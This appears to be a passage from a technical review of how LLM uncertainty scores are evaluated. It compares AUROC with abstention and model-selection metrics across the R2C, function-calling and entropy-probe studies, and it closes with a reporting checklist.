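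At a threshold of 0.9, P(True) let the systems answer 44% of questions, while the two consistency scores let them answer about a third. This threshold is less demanding for P(True) because a model can easily give "True" a probability above 0.9, whereas an agreement score from ten reruns passes only if at least nine of them match.

The effect is concentrated in one dataset, Musique. On PopQA and HotpotQA, P(True) had an average abstain accuracy of 70.8%, compared with 69.9% for self-consistency and 71.3% for reasoning consistency. On Musique, P(True) had 76.6%, while the other two had 83.1% and 83.7%. With P(True), the system answered 28% of the Musique questions, and about 69% of those answers were wrong.

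On Musique, a threshold so strict that the system never answered would have scored 87.2%. So 0.9 can't have been the best threshold for P(True) on that dataset, even though it performed best in the study's small validation search.

The clearest case is SelfAsk on Musique:

| Score | AUROC | AUARC | Abstain accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained documents | 81.3 | 19.4 | 73.0 | 33 |
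| R2C | 75.8 | 19.6 | 88.6 | 7 |
| Always abstain | – | – | 89.6 | 0 |

The retained-documents score had the best AUROC of the 14 scores here, so an operator going by AUROC would choose it. But at the shared threshold of 0.9, it led to far worse decisions than R2C. With it, the system answered a third of the questions, and three quarters of those answers were wrong. The two scores' AUARCs are almost equal, so the difference in abstain accuracy comes mainly from where 0.9 falls on each scale.

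Soudani and colleagues used AUARC to check their threshold. They conclude that the threshold was well chosen because AUARC ranks the scores in the same order as abstain accuracy. This goes too far, since AUARC doesn't depend on the threshold and so can't be used to validate it. The AUARC results do show that P(True) can rank fourth for reasons other than the threshold, although it differs from self-consistency by only 0.4 points on this metric.

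The other reason is probably confident mistakes, which AUARC and AURC penalize much more heavily than AUROC does. P(True) therefore seems to have done worse both because it ranked some wrong answers very high and because it was less strict at 0.9.

R2C's ranking can also depend on the metric. For ReSearch on PopQA, R2C had a higher AUROC than reasoning consistency (86.0 against 82.5) and a higher abstain accuracy, but a lower AUARC (61.2 against 63.1).

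### Comparison with never answering

The always-abstain row depends only on the systems' error rates. Averaged over the 15 combinations, always abstaining gives an abstain accuracy of 72.0% and an abstain F1 of 83.2%.

On abstain accuracy, R2C beats the baseline of always abstaining by 8.2 points, while reasoning consistency beats it by 3.4, self-consistency by 2.2 and P(True) by 0.7. On abstain F1, only R2C beats the baseline, by 2.6 points. The paper reports that R2C leads reasoning consistency by five points on F1, but reasoning consistency does worse on that metric than always abstaining.

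The advantage also depends heavily on the dataset. The next table averages over the five systems.

| Dataset | Abstain accuracy, never answering | Abstain accuracy, R2C | Abstain F1, never answering | Abstain F1, R2C | Coverage, R2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 62.8 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 83.5 | 32 |
| HotpotQA | 66.0 | 74.8 | 79.4 | 81.1 | 31 |
| Musique | 87.2 | 87.4 | 93.2 | 92.9 | 8 |

R2C is clearly worth using on PopQA. On Musique, it scored almost the same as never answering, because it let the systems answer only about 8% of the questions. About half of those answers were wrong. The F1 of 92.9 on Musique mostly reflects how hard the questions were, even though it looks like the best result in the table.

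Even R2C's overall results wouldn't suit a cautious operator. About a third of the answers it let through were wrong, so its utility at this threshold is positive only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about twice the benefit of a right one. Exact-match scoring may have marked some valid answers wrong, so the true error rate may be lower.

### Model selection

For the third test, Soudani and colleagues grouped the five systems' answers to each question by meaning and added up the R2C confidences in each group. They compared this rule with two selectors from earlier work. LLMBlender is a trained ranker, and RAGEnsemble prompts a language model to pick the best answer. The last column shows how much of the gap between the best single system and the oracle each method closed.

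| Method | Exact match | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 24.5% | −59% |
| LLMBlender | 27.5% | −38% |
| Search-R1, the best single system | 33.0% | 0% |
| R2C without grouping | 36.2% | 22% |
| RAGEnsemble | 37.0% | 28% |
| R2C with grouping | 39.9% | 48% |
| Oracle | 47.4% | 100% |

Closing 48% of the gap is a strong result compared with the selectors in earlier sections. The rule significantly beat the best rival selector on all three datasets. R2C without grouping also did better than Search-R1, which suggests that its scores were reasonably comparable across the five systems. Comparable scores may be easier to get here than usual, since all five systems ran on versions of the same model and R2C disturbed them in the same way.

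More than half of the gain over Search-R1 disappears without grouping. Some of the improvement may therefore come from agreement between systems rather than R2C. An unweighted vote among the five answers would settle this, but the paper doesn't report one.

The study also doesn't test P(True), self-consistency or any other uncertainty score in the same selection rule, so it can't show whether R2C's five-point lead in AUROC makes it better for selection than the other scores. Some indirect evidence suggests that the confidences help. RAGEnsemble scored 31.1% with neither uncertainty scores nor grouping, 34.4% with the scores added, and 37.0% with both. LLMBlender improved in the same order, from 22.2% to 25.7% to 27.5%.

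The results also don't compare how much compute each method uses. Generating five answers and scoring each with ten reruns takes 55 full runs per question, while Search-R1 alone takes one and a plain vote takes five. A fairer single-system baseline would run Search-R1 several times and return its most common answer.

The table lists an accuracy of 24.5% for random choice, but choosing uniformly among the five answers should give the average accuracy of the five systems, which is 28.0%. On PopQA the difference is nearly six points, which is unlikely to be due to chance on 500 questions. The selection test may have used slightly different answers or labels from the single-system results, so the shares of the gap closed are approximate.

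### A nearby task: function calling

A model can also act through other software by writing a function call, a command with a name and arguments, such as one to play a certain artist for 20 minutes. A wrong call may be impossible to undo if it transfers money or deletes data, so the system should hold back calls it is unsure about. The scores and metrics are the same as in question answering, although the task is different. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) tested several scores on eight open models with up to 12 billion parameters. They labelled a call as right if its parsed structure matched the reference.

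The table compares sequence probability and semantic entropy, each with an adapted version. The adapted version of sequence probability counts only the tokens that affect what the call does. Semantic entropy compares ten sampled calls and treats any two as equal only if their text is identical, while its adapted version ignores the order of the arguments. Normalized AURC is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one. The last two columns give the prediction–rejection ratio (higher is better) for systems that withhold up to 30% or 50% of calls.

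| Score | AUROC | Normalized AURC (lower is better) | Ratio, up to 30% withheld | Ratio, up to 50% withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Sequence probability, adapted | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Semantic entropy, adapted | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

The adapted sequence probability is best in every column, so choosing by AUROC would have given the right result here. The order of the other scores depends on the metric. Plain sequence probability has a higher AUROC than adapted semantic entropy but does worse when the system withholds at most 30% of calls. The same reversal occurred on all eight sets of requests that the models could have fulfilled. Ye and colleagues explain that the 30% ratio depends only on the most uncertain calls, the ones a real system would withhold, whereas AUROC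 covers the whole ranking.

Semantic entropy also performs much worse on normalized AURC, which depends on the most confident calls. The models gave most tokens in a call a probability close to 1, so the ten samples often meant the same thing, and many calls probably tied at zero entropy. A score with many ties at zero can't rank the confident calls, although it can still identify doubtful ones.

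These differences are small. The typical standard error of the 30% ratio for one model was about 0.05, and Ye and colleagues didn't test the selective metrics for significance. Because their ten test sets overlap, they didn't count wins across them as evidence. They compared AUROCs across the eight models instead and found no significant difference between the two versions of sequence probability.

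The study also reports how much abstaining improves accuracy, which can't be determined from an AUROC of about 0.78 alone. Withholding the 30% most uncertain calls raised accuracy from 79% to 86% on the task that required several calls and a choice of functions, and from just under 92% to 96% on the simplest task.

Unusually, the accuracy of the calls in this study did not rise steadily with P(True). It was about 75% at a confidence of 0.2, fell to about 63% at 0.5, peaked near 90% at 0.8 and then declined again. An increasing function cannot calibrate such a score, and a single threshold cannot select its best answers. If something similar happened in the R2C study, it would help explain why P(True) did poorly at 0.9, but the two tasks differ enough that this is only a possibility.

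### Entropy combined with a correctness probe

In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) examined whether a system could keep to a stated error rate. They tested four open models with three to eight billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets: TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions) and MedicalQA (medical exam questions without the answer options).

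They started from the known weakness that semantic entropy misses mistakes a model makes consistently. Many of Qwen3-4B's answers to TriviaQA questions had an entropy of zero, and some of those answers were wrong. The system must answer all the zero-entropy questions or none of them, so its error rate can't go below the error rate within that group. For Ministral-8B on BioASQ, entropy-based scores couldn't bring the error rate below 15% unless the system answered almost no questions.

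The researchers added a trained probe and combined its prediction with the entropy using logistic regression. This could help because the probe gave different values to answers that had tied at zero entropy.

They then tuned a threshold on 150 questions to meet each target error rate from 5% to 30%, and measured the error rate on 150 others. Target calibration error is the average difference between the target and measured error rates. The table shows the results on TriviaQA.

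| Model | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, combined | Target error, entropy | Target error, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.884 | 0.863 | 0.041 | 0.049 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.844 | 0.910 | 0.045 | 0.077 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.752 | 0.785 | 0.215 | 0.057 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.823 | 0.796 | 0.036 | 0.029 |

The two metrics agree on which score is better for Llama and Gemma but disagree for Qwen and Ministral. The combined score gave Qwen its highest AUROC but missed the targets by more than entropy alone did. For Ministral, the combined score had a lower AUROC but met the targets slightly better.

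The contrast is even sharper for Gemma. Entropy alone and the probe alone both had an AUROC of 0.752, but their target errors were 0.215 and 0.074, respectively. These figures are unstable because there were so few test questions. The bootstrap standard deviation for entropy was about 0.15, so the contrast may be partly due to chance.

Combining the signals improved most results when averaged over the models, but it could also make results worse. For Ministral on MedicalQA, AUROC fell from 0.772 to 0.628 and the target error rose from 0.196 to 0.532. The model got only 23% of those questions right, and the probe alone was barely better than chance.

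Phillips and colleagues recommend reporting target calibration error alongside AUROC. It measures what an operator cares about, which is how close the system's error rate is to the target. But it counts an error rate below the target as a miss, just like one above it, although only an error rate above the target is dangerous. And when a system abstains on everything, the calculation uses the model's overall error rate, so a system that gave no wrong answers appears to have missed the target badly. To interpret the metric, readers also need to know the coverage and whether the error rate was above or below the target.

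### Studies in which the metrics agree

The same scores often do best on both AUROC and selective metrics. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) tested many scores on language model agents, which carry out tasks over several turns. The median rank correlation between the scores' order by AUROC and their order by prediction–rejection ratio was 0.95, where 1 means the same order. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026), the training method RLCR lowered AUROC and worsened both selective metrics.

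This agreement is partly a result of how the metrics are defined. According to the second paper, selective areas depend only on the ranking, as AUROC does. Even when the rank correlation across many scores is high, scores with adjacent ranks can swap places, and an operator choosing between the best two or three needs to know about those swaps.

### A checklist for reporting all three tests

Most of the uncertainties above come from missing figures that would have been easy to publish. A study that reports AUROC, abstention and model selection should include the following.

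For all three tests:

- Use the same answers and labels throughout, and publish the score and label of every answer. Readers can then calculate any metric that the paper leaves out.
- State how the labels were made, and check a sample by hand.
- Give each model's accuracy on each dataset. The always-abstain baseline follows from it.
- Compare scores on the same questions with a paired test. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) does this for AUROC by using identical bootstrap resamples for both scores.
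- Report the extra model calls that each score needs.

For AUROC:

- Report it for each model and dataset separately, with a confidence interval and the numbers of right and wrong answers.
- If one threshold will cover several kinds of question, also report AUROC on the mixture. Ye and colleagues point out that it can be lower than on any of the parts.
- Say how many answers share the same score, especially at the confident end.

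For abstention:

- Choose a threshold for each score separately, on questions outside the test set, and report its value.
- Publish the counts of all four outcomes, or at least coverage and selective risk.
- Include the results for always answering and always abstaining, separately for each dataset.
- State how much worse a wrong answer is than an abstention, and report utility at that cost.
- If the threshold was meant to meet a target error rate, report the rate it achieved and whether it missed on the safe side.
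- Add one metric that needs no threshold, such as AURC, to help separate a poor ranking from a poor threshold.

For model selection:

- Report random choice, the best single model, an unweighted vote and the oracle.
- Put every uncertainty score through the same selection rule, with and without grouping.
- Count the questions on which the candidates include both a right and a wrong answer, since no selector can make a difference on the others.
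- Give the best single model the same computing budget as the selector, for example by letting it answer several times and taking a vote.
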